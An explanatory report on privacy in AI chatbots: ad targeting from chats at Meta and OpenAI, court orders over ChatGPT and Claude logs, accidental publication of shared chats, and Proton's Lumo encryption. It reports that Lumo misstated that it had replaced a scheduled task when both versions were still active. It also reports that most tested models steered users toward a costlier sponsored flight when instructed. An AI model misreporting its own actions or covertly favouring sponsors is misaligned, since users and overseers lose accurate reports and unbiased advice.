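| Excluded subjects | Religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs, union membership | Personal and mental health, politics, serious personal hardship and others |
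| Opt-out | None for the use of chats | Turn off personalisation, accept lower limits on the free plan, or pay for Plus |

### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta (2025) announced the change in October 2025, when more than a billion people a month were using Meta AI. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and might then start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Proton criticised the practice on the day it began, in *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). The article's basic description of the practice matches Meta's.

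Users can adjust which ads they see, but they can't opt out of having their chats with Meta AI used to personalize ads. *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025) reported that the company confirmed this to the regulatory news service MLex. WhatsApp chats with Meta AI don't affect people's Facebook and Instagram ads if they keep WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, which links their Meta accounts. The EU, the UK and South Korea were only "initially" exempt, but *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) still listed all three on 6 December 2026.

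Meta's announcement doesn't cover what advertisers receive. Under Meta's usual system, an advertiser describes an audience, and Meta delivers the ad and reports the results without giving the advertiser a list of the people in that audience. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Facebook's revised policy no longer details which information the company uses to choose ads, so outsiders have less to check its practices against.

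### OpenAI's ads in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ChatGPT ads began in the United States, expanded to 31 European countries in August 2026, and were in 89 countries by 21 October, with more than 100,000 advertisers having run campaigns. Only adults on the Free and Go plans see ads. Go costs $8 a month in the US, so some paying customers see them.

Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's advertiser guide, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that these hints guide the matching but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. A language model uses several messages to work out what the user wants and runs an auction among advertisers, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The ads compete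 on queries that OpenAI's system writes. Advertisers can't see these queries, according to Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

In *Ads in ChatGPT*, its help page for users, OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses. But advertisers can send data to OpenAI. They can upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers and bid more when one of those people is using ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, each list must have at least 25,000 matched users, and advertisers can't see which customers matched. Advertisers can also put OpenAI's tracking code, called a pixel, on their websites to record what people do there. When Zoltan's site tested US telehealth companies, the pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

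OpenAI had added these tools within about six months of its first ad. Google and Meta built their advertising businesses with similar ones, so ChatGPT now resembles the older surveillance economy in more ways than just showing ads.

Users can turn personalisation off, so that ads are based only on the current chat and basic context such as location. They can also remove ads from the free plan by accepting fewer messages and losing tools such as image generation. OpenAI doesn't yet offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, but this restriction doesn't cover Britain.

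### Google, xAI and other providers

Google's Gemini app has no ads, and Google doesn't use its chats for advertising by default. That may change. Zoltan cites a 1 December report of a job advertisement for someone to bring ads to Gemini. Google already places ads in the AI answers in its search results. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that these ads use Google's existing auction systems and signals. xAI promised advertisers paid placement in Grok in August 2025, but Zoltan found no sign of a launch. Microsoft shows ads in Copilot, and Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of them.

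### One question about debt

Suppose an American man types, "I owe $6,000 on two credit cards. What's the cheapest way to pay it off?" A company could make money from his question by choosing an ad based on the current conversation, by using a stored profile to target him, or by selling what it has learned about him.

If ChatGPT uses only the current conversation to choose ads, a user who asks about card debt might see an ad for a budgeting app or a personal loan. OpenAI allows loan and credit card ads from approved American advertisers but bans ads for debt settlement and credit repair. If the user asks about walking boots the next day, they see ads for boots. This method needs no lasting record of the debt, though OpenAI will usually have stored the chat anyway.

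If the company stores a profile of him, his debt can affect the ads he sees later. If he has left personalisation on and asks ChatGPT about used cars three weeks later, the system may take the earlier chat into account and favour an ad for a car loan over one for a dealer. If he had asked Meta AI the same question, he might see loan ads on Instagram, because Meta's list of excluded subjects doesn't include money. In both cases the company keeps the information and charges lenders to advertise to people like him.

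Selling the data would mean giving a lender or data broker a record that links his name or email address to the debt. The buyer could then use it to set his interest rate or sell it again, and he would have no setting to stop it. Most respondents to the British survey by Malki and colleagues were highly concerned about the similar practice of selling predictions to credit agencies. OpenAI and Meta both say they don't sell users' data, and there is no evidence that either sells chats.

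However, a lender can learn about the debt without buying any data. It could write a context hint about people paying off credit cards and add a tracking tag to the ad's link. If he clicks and fills in an application, the lender knows his name and that he probably came from a conversation about card debt. The lender can't be certain, because ads are matched loosely to conversations, but it would have a good idea of the chat's subject without OpenAI breaking its promise to keep the chat private.

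OpenAI's US privacy policy, which Zoltan quotes, also allows it to share "limited information with select marketing partners" and to receive information from advertisers about purchases. A spokesperson told Adweek that the shared data can include cookie or device identifiers but not conversations.

Web trackers can also reveal what a chat is about. IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found that six of the nine chatbots it tested passed chat titles or links to trackers, as Rijo (2026) reported in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. The chatbot usually writes the title as a summary of the chat, so a tracker might receive "Paying off credit card debt". Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. Pages that Grok users had shared sent TikTok a screenshot.

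### Exclusions for sensitive subjects

Meta's list of excluded subjects closely follows the special categories in EU law, so it doesn't include debt, divorce or unemployment. The promise also covers only ads, and Meta doesn't rule out using a conversation about depression to recommend posts or groups.

OpenAI has a broader list. Its *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, rule out ads in conversations that reveal a sensitive health condition, grief, loneliness, relationship distress, housing instability or "serious financial hardship". The woman who asked about her separation, mortgage and infection should see no ad, for three reasons. The man with $6,000 of card debt probably isn't in *serious* hardship, so he would be eligible for ads unless he added that he couldn't pay his rent.

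Software has to decide whether a conversation is too sensitive to use for advertising. Under OpenAI's rules, it should consider the subject, whether that subject is central to the conversation, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily exclude the conversation. Meta's announcement doesn't explain how it classifies chats. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a language model can reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. Neither company's rules include an error rate, which would help answer this.

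Even a low error rate would affect many people. The health category made up 5.7% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' study, or about 143 million a day. If one in ten of those was sensitive and the software missed 1% of the sensitive ones, about 140,000 sensitive messages a day would be eligible for an ad, before subtracting messages from people on ad-free plans.

OpenAI has also narrowed its original promise. At launch, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. In April, the company stopped blocking medical, legal and financial advice by default, which Search Engine Journal contrasted with the launch announcement. According to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, a spokesperson gave general questions about diet and exercise as examples of acceptable contexts. The distinction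 is reasonable, since general exercise questions usually reveal little that is private. But OpenAI relaxed a voluntary rule after only two months, which supports the University of Sydney's (2026) doubts about whether its safeguards will last once advertising is central to its business.

In Europe, the accuracy of the exclusions has legal consequences. Cornelißen (2026) explained in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads but on legitimate interests for generic ones, which it chooses based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. Legitimate interests alone can't justify using special-category data, such as health data. The software must examine a chat about an infection to determine that it should carry no ad, and it is uncertain whether a court would regard that check as part of the advertising.

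Even if a company classified every sensitive conversation correctly, it could still infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Over a few weeks, the woman might ask for a cheap menu for one, the price of a second-hand engagement ring and the rent on a one-bedroom flat. None of these questions is about her marriage or her mortgage, but together they suggest that both are in trouble. *Ad policies* covers where ads may appear, but not whether a conversation too sensitive to carry an ad can still influence an ad in a later one.

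### Tests of commercial steering

OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems and don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders can't check this directly, but researchers have tested what happens when a chatbot's operator allows advertising in the answers.

Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models a mild instruction to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated the test on 12 models, reports that most of the original 23 recommended the sponsored flight. In the repeat, a short request from the user for a table stopped the sponsored recommendations, though few people who trust a chatbot would think to ask for one. The table may have helped because it puts the prices side by side.

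Users may not notice such steering. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan assigned 179 people to a chatbot with no ads, one with labelled ads in its answers, or one with unlabelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the unlabelled ads and rated answers containing them more highly, but considered the practice manipulative once they learned of it.

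OpenAI's labelled boxes below the answer are much milder advertising than the steering in these experiments. But the results suggest that many users couldn't tell if a provider broke its promise.

### Whether advertising rewards intimate conversations

Social media companies learned to keep people scrolling because more time on the site meant more ads and better data. Critics expect the same of chatbot companies. One told Fortune (2025) that advertising probably adds to Meta's financial incentive to keep people talking to its chatbots, whether or not the conversations help them. Meta sells no ads inside the chat, so it gains mainly information from longer conversations, and it gains more when people reveal more.

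OpenAI's incentives are less clear. It says it doesn't optimise for time spent, and it charges advertisers for views or clicks. It earns the same from a $4 click after two minutes as after two hours, although every extra answer gives it another place to show an ad. Under OpenAI's rules, a lonely user who talks all evening about a bereavement should produce no advertising revenue that evening, whereas someone comparing washing machines might. OpenAI therefore earns money directly from talk about shopping, and only indirectly from intimate conversations, if they help the system choose later ads.

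Advertising is also still a small business for OpenAI relative to its audience. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. That is less than $1 a year per user, compared with $240 from an American who subscribes to Plus. The average includes subscribers and people in countries without ads, so revenue per person who sees ads is higher. Meta earned nearly $50 in advertising per daily user in 2024, which shows how much OpenAI could gain from better targeting.

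Subscriptions let a company earn money without targeting ads, so it has no advertiser to use a customer's remark about debt. It still has an incentive to make people attached to its chatbot, because attached customers are less likely to cancel, but each extra message adds to its computing costs.

OpenAI's main defence is that ads pay for free access. This is a serious argument, since many people who can't afford $20 a month need advice as much as those who can. But it justifies showing ads more than it justifies using past chats to choose them. OpenAI runs ads in the EU without using past chats, so it evidently considers such ads worth running, even if they earn less per user.

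Defenders can also point out that search engines and social networks already target people in this way. Meta itself equates a chat about hiking with a post or a "like" on the same subject. That is fair for hiking, but OpenAI sells its ads on the difference between chatbots and search. *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) tells marketers that instead of typing a few keywords, people can explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". Meta's comparison is weakest for things people keep private. In DuckDuckGo's survey, roughly one in three AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone close to them or a professional, and they are unlikely to have posted it on Facebook.

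## Courts, police and accidental publication

A conversation with a chatbot can also reach opposing lawyers, the police or anyone with a search engine, because the provider or the user has stored a copy. How the provider earns its money makes little difference. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads, yet it agreed to hand over five million users' conversations in a lawsuit, according to *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI's running account of its own legal battle. Such cases support Auphan's view that confiding in a chatbot is risky, but not his claim that AI is worsening the surveillance economy, because nobody in them used the chats to target advertising.

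### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles without permission to build their AI. Other newspapers and authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling 16 of them together. One issue is whether ChatGPT repeats the publishers' articles to its users. The best evidence is the text of its answers, so the publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs.

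In January 2025, the news organisations suing OpenAI asked magistrate judge Ona Wang to make the company preserve ChatGPT conversations. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, Wang suggested that users who heard about the case might delete conversations to cover their tracks. She refused the request, but asked why OpenAI couldn't separate and anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. On 13 May, she ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on.

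The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also covered developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. If someone deleted a chat about an abortion that June, OpenAI had to keep its copy past the usual 30 days. The company said only a small legal and security team could open these copies, and only to meet legal obligations.

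OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who immediately rejected them. He suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, according to the Ars Technica article *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI's promise to delete data had always had this exception, and a lawsuit between two companies triggered it for hundreds of millions of people who were not involved.

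OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. In *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the publishers could still seek access to logs already saved, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the publishers had flagged. OpenAI said it would keep a limited set of chats from April to September 2025, but none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

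### The 20 million logs

The publishers also wanted to examine ordinary conversations that users had not deleted. By OpenAI's account, they first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

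OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, and proposed to search it and supply only the relevant chats. According to *OpenAI slams court order*, another Ars Technica article, it told the court that more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with the case. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI argued that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

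The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since most of these users had done nothing connected with the case. But a search for passages from the *Times* could miss close paraphrases, and measuring how often ChatGPT repeats articles requires also counting the chats in which it doesn't. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as the National Law Review (2026) reported.

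The order does not make the chats public. OpenAI said that the *Times*'s outside lawyers and their technical consultants could read them, under a duty of confidentiality, after software had removed identifying details. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Fewer redactions make the logs more useful as evidence, but also make it more likely that a reader could recognise someone, as reporters recognised Thelma Arnold from her AOL searches.

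The publishers say OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of consumer logs for storage. If 20 billion conversations were eligible for the sample, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. But someone who had 500 conversations in those two years would have had about a 39% chance that the lawyers received at least one.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs. They dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described them as "recently discovered" anonymous conversations and said the privacy safeguards were still to be settled. The discovery shows that a provider can hold copies of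 users' chats outside the main log, where its own lawyers may overlook them.

In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence. They say it deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued and kept deleting logs after Wang's order, so that it had to replace more than a million chats in the sample. OpenAI had told its users in 2025 that it was complying with the order and storing the covered chats separately. If the publishers are right, some chats that users believed were saved under the order are gone. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, which covered the motion in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). OpenAI's own account of the case, which runs to the end of October, mentions no decision on the motion, but the company chooses what to include.

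On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had also yet to rule on the main question of fair use, the legal doctrine on which OpenAI relies.

OpenAI has presented itself throughout as its users' defender. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, objected that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. That is a little unfair, because many users want their old conversations, and Wang's order forced OpenAI to keep chats it would have deleted. But Kriger is right about retention, because courts can't demand a log that no longer exists. Training and advertising don't create the legal risk, but they can increase it by giving providers reasons to keep more data.

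### Claude and a fraud defence

Bradley Heppner, a businessman, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a criminal investigation. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. Before his arrest, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he later shared the contents with them. FBI agents searched his home in November and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

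His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer out of evidence, protected the documents. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, disagreed, in what he believed was the first ruling in the country on the question. He gave three reasons:

- Claude isn't a lawyer.
- The exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities.
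- Heppner hadn't used Claude for the purpose of getting legal advice. Because his lawyers had not told him to use it, the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any, and not whether he later shared the results with them. Rakoff considered this perhaps the closest of the three questions.

Rakoff also refused protection under the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not show his lawyers' strategy. He wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude.

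Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality has the widest consequences. He took from Stein's January order in the copyright case the idea that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclose to a provider that routinely keeps them. That order concerned handing over anonymised logs, but a month later it helped defeat a named defendant's claim. His reasoning also means a provider's terms can weaken its customers' position in court. The policy Rakoff cited dates from February 2025, about seven months before Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default, so his point about training may be weaker than his point about disclosure.

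The ruling is narrower than some headlines implied. The law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the idea that using AI for legal matters automatically gives up privilege. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may also treat business versions of chatbots differently if they come with confidentiality guarantees.

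Other courts have ruled the opposite way. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which AI Law Wiki pairs with this case, the court protected material that a party had prepared with AI for a lawsuit. A court in Texas protected someone's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026), *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. People who use a chatbot to prepare a case therefore can't know in advance whether their opponents will be able to read the results.

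None of these decisions settles whether a chat about depression could be privileged, as talks with a therapist are in American courts. Rakoff's reasoning makes that unlikely. He quoted the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", which a user can't have with a chatbot.

### How often the authorities ask

Investigators and opponents in court can obtain a user's chats without any request to the provider. The FBI took Heppner's documents from his home, so agents would have had them even if Anthropic had deleted its logs sooner or been unable to read them. An opponent in a civil case can also ask the user for the chats. In an American divorce, for example, a husband's lawyer could demand his wife's chatbot conversations about money if they were relevant to the settlement.

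OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for user data every six months. The totals for late 2024 and early 2025 ranged from dozens to the low hundreds. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 200 requests in half a year, each for a different account, would be one for every four million users. The risk to an average user is therefore tiny, but these counts leave out chats that police find on a phone or laptop and demands from private opponents in lawsuits. A single request can also cover several accounts.

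The number of cases seems to be rising. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarises an August *Washington Post* investigation, which found "a growing number of Americans" whose private chats had become public in court. Chatbot use has grown too, so any given conversation isn't necessarily more likely to end up in court.

### Altman's "AI privilege"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" as a remedy in June 2025, while his company was fighting the preservation order (VentureBeat, *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*). He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

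The best argument for the idea is that the law protects such conversations so that people will speak frankly and get proper help. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may need frank advice just as much. Under Rakoff's approach, a rich defendant who pays a lawyer to direct the use of a chatbot might gain protection, while a poor one who asks the same questions alone gets none.

Robbins objects that a chatbot, unlike a lawyer, is not a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. Every privilege also keeps relevant evidence from the court, so judges interpret privileges narrowly. A broad AI privilege could exclude from evidence one person's probing questions about a poison as well as another's questions about an illness.

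Such a privilege would also benefit OpenAI, because the logs are evidence about its own product. A privilege normally belongs to the client, so users could still release their chats to sue the company. Outsiders such as the *Times* would find it much harder to get them.

A privilege would also restrict only what courts can obtain. It would not stop a provider from training on a conversation about a divorce or using it to choose an advertisement. Lawyers may not use a client's secrets that way, and if providers want the law to treat chats like legal consultations, they should accept similar limits. Those limits would answer part of Rakoff's objection that the chats aren't confidential.

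OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was developing encryption on the user's device to make private conversations inaccessible even to the company. A provider without the key can't give a court readable text, whether or not the law treats the conversations as privileged. The encryption would not protect a copy on the user's laptop.

### Shared chats, a public feed and an open database

A judge decided who could read the conversations in the copyright and fraud cases, but there is no such check when conversations are published by accident. Fast Company reported the first count of exposed ChatGPT conversations, Forbes reported the count for Grok, and 404 Media reported the figures for Chat & Ask AI, an app that lets people use several companies' models.

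| Service | Reported | How the chats became accessible | Scale | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | June 2025 | Users posted them to the app's public Discover feed, often without realising it | Meta gave no total | A clearer warning before posting |
| ChatGPT | July 2025 | Users created a share link and ticked a box that let search engines list it | About 4,500 in the first count; later collections reached about 100,000 | OpenAI removed the box and asked search engines to drop the pages |
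| Grok | August 2025 | The share button created a web page that search engines could list, without warning the user | More than 370,000 | xAI announced none when the story broke |
| Chat & Ask AI | Early 2026 | The developer left a database open | About 300 million messages from more than 25 million users | The developer closed the database |

A share link opens a copy of the conversation on a public web page. People usually make one to send to a friend or colleague, and they tend to think of it as private because nobody else knows the address. Search engines find such pages by following links, and list them unless the site tells them not to. ChatGPT users had to take an extra step to make a shared conversation "discoverable" before search engines could list it, but some seem not to have understood what the word meant. Grok did not give users this choice.

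Meta's feed was part of the app, so people could see its posts without using a search engine. Some users published medical and legal questions under accounts that showed their real names. The warning Meta added could prevent new mistakes, but people had already read the earlier posts.

Removing a page from Google has the same limitation. *Chatbot Confessions* uses shared chats collected after OpenAI withdrew the option to make them searchable. The early counts cover only the chats journalists could find, many of which were harmless.

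Some ChatGPT prompts that users had not shared leaked into Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches lead people to their pages. ChatGPT had apparently passed on users' own words when it searched the web for answers. OpenAI said it had fixed a fault that affected a small number of queries.

The Chat & Ask AI exposure was far larger than the others, and users could not have prevented it by avoiding a particular button. A security researcher found the open database and alerted the developer. Neither the discovery nor the database's closure shows whether criminals copied the messages. The app sent users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google but stored the conversations itself, so users could not have learned about the exposed database from OpenAI's privacy policy.

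## Proton's private chatbot and Proton's own record

If someone had left Proton's chat database open in the same way, a visitor would have found only encrypted text. Proton encrypts saved conversations with Lumo, its chatbot, so that only the user's password can open them. This protects old chats well, but the model has to process each new message unencrypted to answer it. For that step, users have to rely on Proton's honesty, its security and the laws it must obey.

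### Lumo's models, policies and price

Proton launched Lumo in July 2025 and announced the current version, Lumo 2.0, on 30 June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Proton Lumo 2.0 Adds Image Generation, Memory, Stronger Web Search* (2026). Users can choose between a smaller model, Lite, and a stronger one, Max. Proton reported that Max scored 51 and Lite 34 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of skills such as coding and scientific reasoning. The previous version scored 15. Citing Proton's own user tests, chief executive Andy Yen said that for many uses people could no longer notice a difference in quality between Max and the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Proton Announces Lumo 2.0* (2026). Those uses may not include the hardest tasks.

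Proton adapts models that other organisations have released. Its support page *Lumo privacy* lists two Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3), the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, and two image models. Using a Chinese model doesn't send chats to China, because Proton runs a copy on servers it controls. The model's origin could still affect its answers, for example about Chinese politics.

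Proton promises to keep no logs of chats and not to train on them. The one exception is feedback on an Apertus answer, which Proton anonymises and shares with the university teams behind the model if the user agrees. Requiring consent is stricter than at providers where a thumbs up overrides an opt-out from training without notice. If web search is on, Lumo may also send a simplified version of the question to outside search services, according to Proton's *Lumo Privacy Policy*.

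Lumo's free version limits messages, saved history and use of Max, and the Lumo Plus subscription raises those limits, according to Proton's *Plans to elevate your AI experience*. Plus cost $12.99 a month at launch, as Smith (2025) reported in *Proton Announced 'Lumo' as a Privacy-First Chatbot*. Neowin reported an introductory price of $11.99 per user a month, billed annually, for the business version. More than 10 million people had started using Lumo by June 2026, though that figure probably includes many who tried it once and left.

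### From typing to storage

Proton explained Lumo's encryption in detail for the first version, and its current support page confirms the main points. Suppose the woman whose husband has moved out types her message into Lumo instead:

1. Her app fetches a public key from Proton's model server. Anyone can lock data with this key, but only the server has the private key that unlocks it.
2. The app creates a new secret key for this request and encrypts the conversation with it. It then locks the secret key with the server's public key, and adds an identifier that helps detect tampering.
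3. The app sends the package over an ordinary encrypted web connection. Proton's outer servers remove the web encryption and pass on the package, which they can't read.
4. The model server unlocks the secret key, decrypts the conversation and gives the model the readable text.
5. The server encrypts the reply with the same secret key and sends it back piece by piece. Proton says the server then forgets the request.
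6. Her app encrypts her message and the reply again for storage, using a key that ultimately depends on her password. It uploads the result to Proton, which can't open it.

Proton calls the protection in the first five steps "user-to-Lumo" encryption and acknowledges that it isn't end-to-end encryption in the usual sense. One end is a computer that Proton owns, and Proton controls the private key on it. The company behind an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, by contrast, has no key to its users' messages.

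Zero-access storage begins only after that computer has read the text. This storage protects the woman if a thief later copies the database, but not if someone has already changed the model server to secretly save each message. She couldn't detect such a change from her phone.

Old messages also become readable again. Because the server keeps nothing, her app must send the whole conversation each time she adds to it. If she writes 20 messages in one conversation, the server decrypts the first one 20 times. Facts saved by Lumo's memory feature must also reach the model in readable form before it can use them.

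Lumo's desktop app, released in November 2026, can expose much more than chats because it can connect to a user's files, Google Drive and Proton Mail. In *Proton's Lumo is Finally Useful and Gives Us Hope*, Rudra (2026) describes connecting it to a Proton Mail inbox and getting a good summary of two weeks' press releases. The model has to receive text from the emails to summarize them, so messages that Proton couldn't read in the mailbox become briefly readable on its model server.

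The app can also do this on a schedule, such as summarising an inbox every week (Sneddon, 2026, *Proton's Lumo AI chatbot is now available on Linux desktops*). Proton itself has warned about the privacy risks of AI agents that act without a prompt. Lumo's users decide what it may access and which actions need their approval, but they also need accurate reports of what it has done. In Rudra's test, Lumo said it had replaced a scheduled task when both versions were still active.

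Reports differ on who can use the app. Sneddon wrote that a free account is enough. Twelve days later, Belfiore (2026) wrote in *On a ouvert nos fichiers et nos mails à l’IA de Proton* that the app requires Lumo Plus, and that connecting email also requires a paid Proton Mail account.

### Proton's claims about Lumo

Proton is less careful in its advertising than in its technical explanation. In a guide to AI privacy, it claims that "no one, not even Proton" can access users' files and chats. That is true of saved chats, but not of a message that its server is processing. Lumo's home page says "Lumo saves nothing on our servers", although the support page explains that saved chats sync to those servers in encrypted form. Proton isn't hiding how Lumo works, but someone who reads only the sales pages will probably overestimate the protection it offers.

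On the home page, Proton also describes Lumo's code as fully open source and says this lets anyone check that it never trains on chats. The published apps' code shows how they encrypt a message but not what the model server does after decrypting it, so outsiders can't use that code to rule out logging or training.

When Lumo launched, the European Open Source AI Index, which rates AI systems by how much their makers disclose, found nothing open about it and called it the least open "open" assistant the index had ever added. Proton has since published the code of its web, phone and desktop apps, so that part of the criticism is out of date, but the objection about the server still stands.

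### Other private designs

Proton justifies letting its server read messages by citing experiments in which a model computing on encrypted data took more than a day to reply. In *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, a request on Proton's feedback site, a customer called this a false choice because sealed hardware already exists. The customer is right that Proton has more options than it discusses. The table compares Lumo with three other designs.

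| Design | Who can read a message | Whom the user must still trust | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumo | Proton's model server, while it answers | Proton, its staff and its security | Probably some on hard tasks |
| Proxy that hides identity (Duck.ai) | The company running the model, without the user's internet address | DuckDuckGo to hide the address, and the model company to respect limits on storage and training | Little in the answers, but fewer features |
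| Sealed hardware (Apple's Private Cloud Compute) | Nobody outside the sealed system, if it works as designed | The makers of the hardware and software, and the experts who check them | Little from the sealing itself, but users get only the models on offer |
| Model on the user's own device | Anyone who can unlock or hack the device | The makers of the device and the software | Usually the most, because only smaller models fit |

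A proxy hides where a message comes from, but not what it contains. The deputy head who mentions a village school and panic attacks would be as easy to recognise through Duck.ai as through ChatGPT. But someone who asks a general question about chlamydia would reveal almost nothing and could get an answer from a leading commercial model.

Sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, protects text during the step where Lumo exposes it. The chips encrypt the computer's memory, which the machine's owner could otherwise read. Before sending anything, the user's app can require cryptographic proof of which software is running. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells such a service. Its *Security Model* documentation lists the machine's owner, the model's maker and Cohere itself among the parties the service aims to shut out.

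Sealed hardware isn't perfectly secure. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000, although they needed physical access to the machine. The proof of which software is running also helps only if independent experts have checked that software. Still, a dishonest employee would find it much harder to get data from sealed hardware than from a server that handles readable text in ordinary memory.

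If the model runs on a phone or laptop, the user's conversations don't have to go to a provider. Apple, which sells the devices, argues for this approach in *Private Cloud Compute*, saying that users control their own hardware and that Apple has no special access to it. But it adds that more sophisticated requests need larger models in the cloud. A local model also wouldn't have stopped the FBI from seizing Bradley Heppner's documents at his home.

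### What Proton has given the authorities

Proton must obey valid legal orders. By its own count, it complied with 5,971 of 6,378 orders in 2023 and 10,368 of 11,023 in 2024, or about 94% in both years. The 2024 total is about one order for every 10,000 of its roughly 100 million accounts. It is also far higher than OpenAI's few hundred requests, probably because criminals and activists who want to stay anonymous use encrypted email. These figures predate Lumo, so they don't measure how often investigators ask about chatbot users.

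In 2021, French police were investigating climate activists who had occupied buildings in Paris. At their request, Swiss authorities ordered Proton to start recording the internet address of someone using a particular email account. Proton supplied the address and the type of device, which helped the police find an activist, but it couldn't supply the contents of the encrypted emails. Proton then removed a statement from its website that it didn't log internet addresses by default.

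In a case that became public in 2024, Spanish police wanted to identify a supporter of the Catalan independence movement. Proton again couldn't open the emails, but it gave Swiss authorities the recovery address the user had added. That address belonged to an Apple account, and Apple supplied the person's name.

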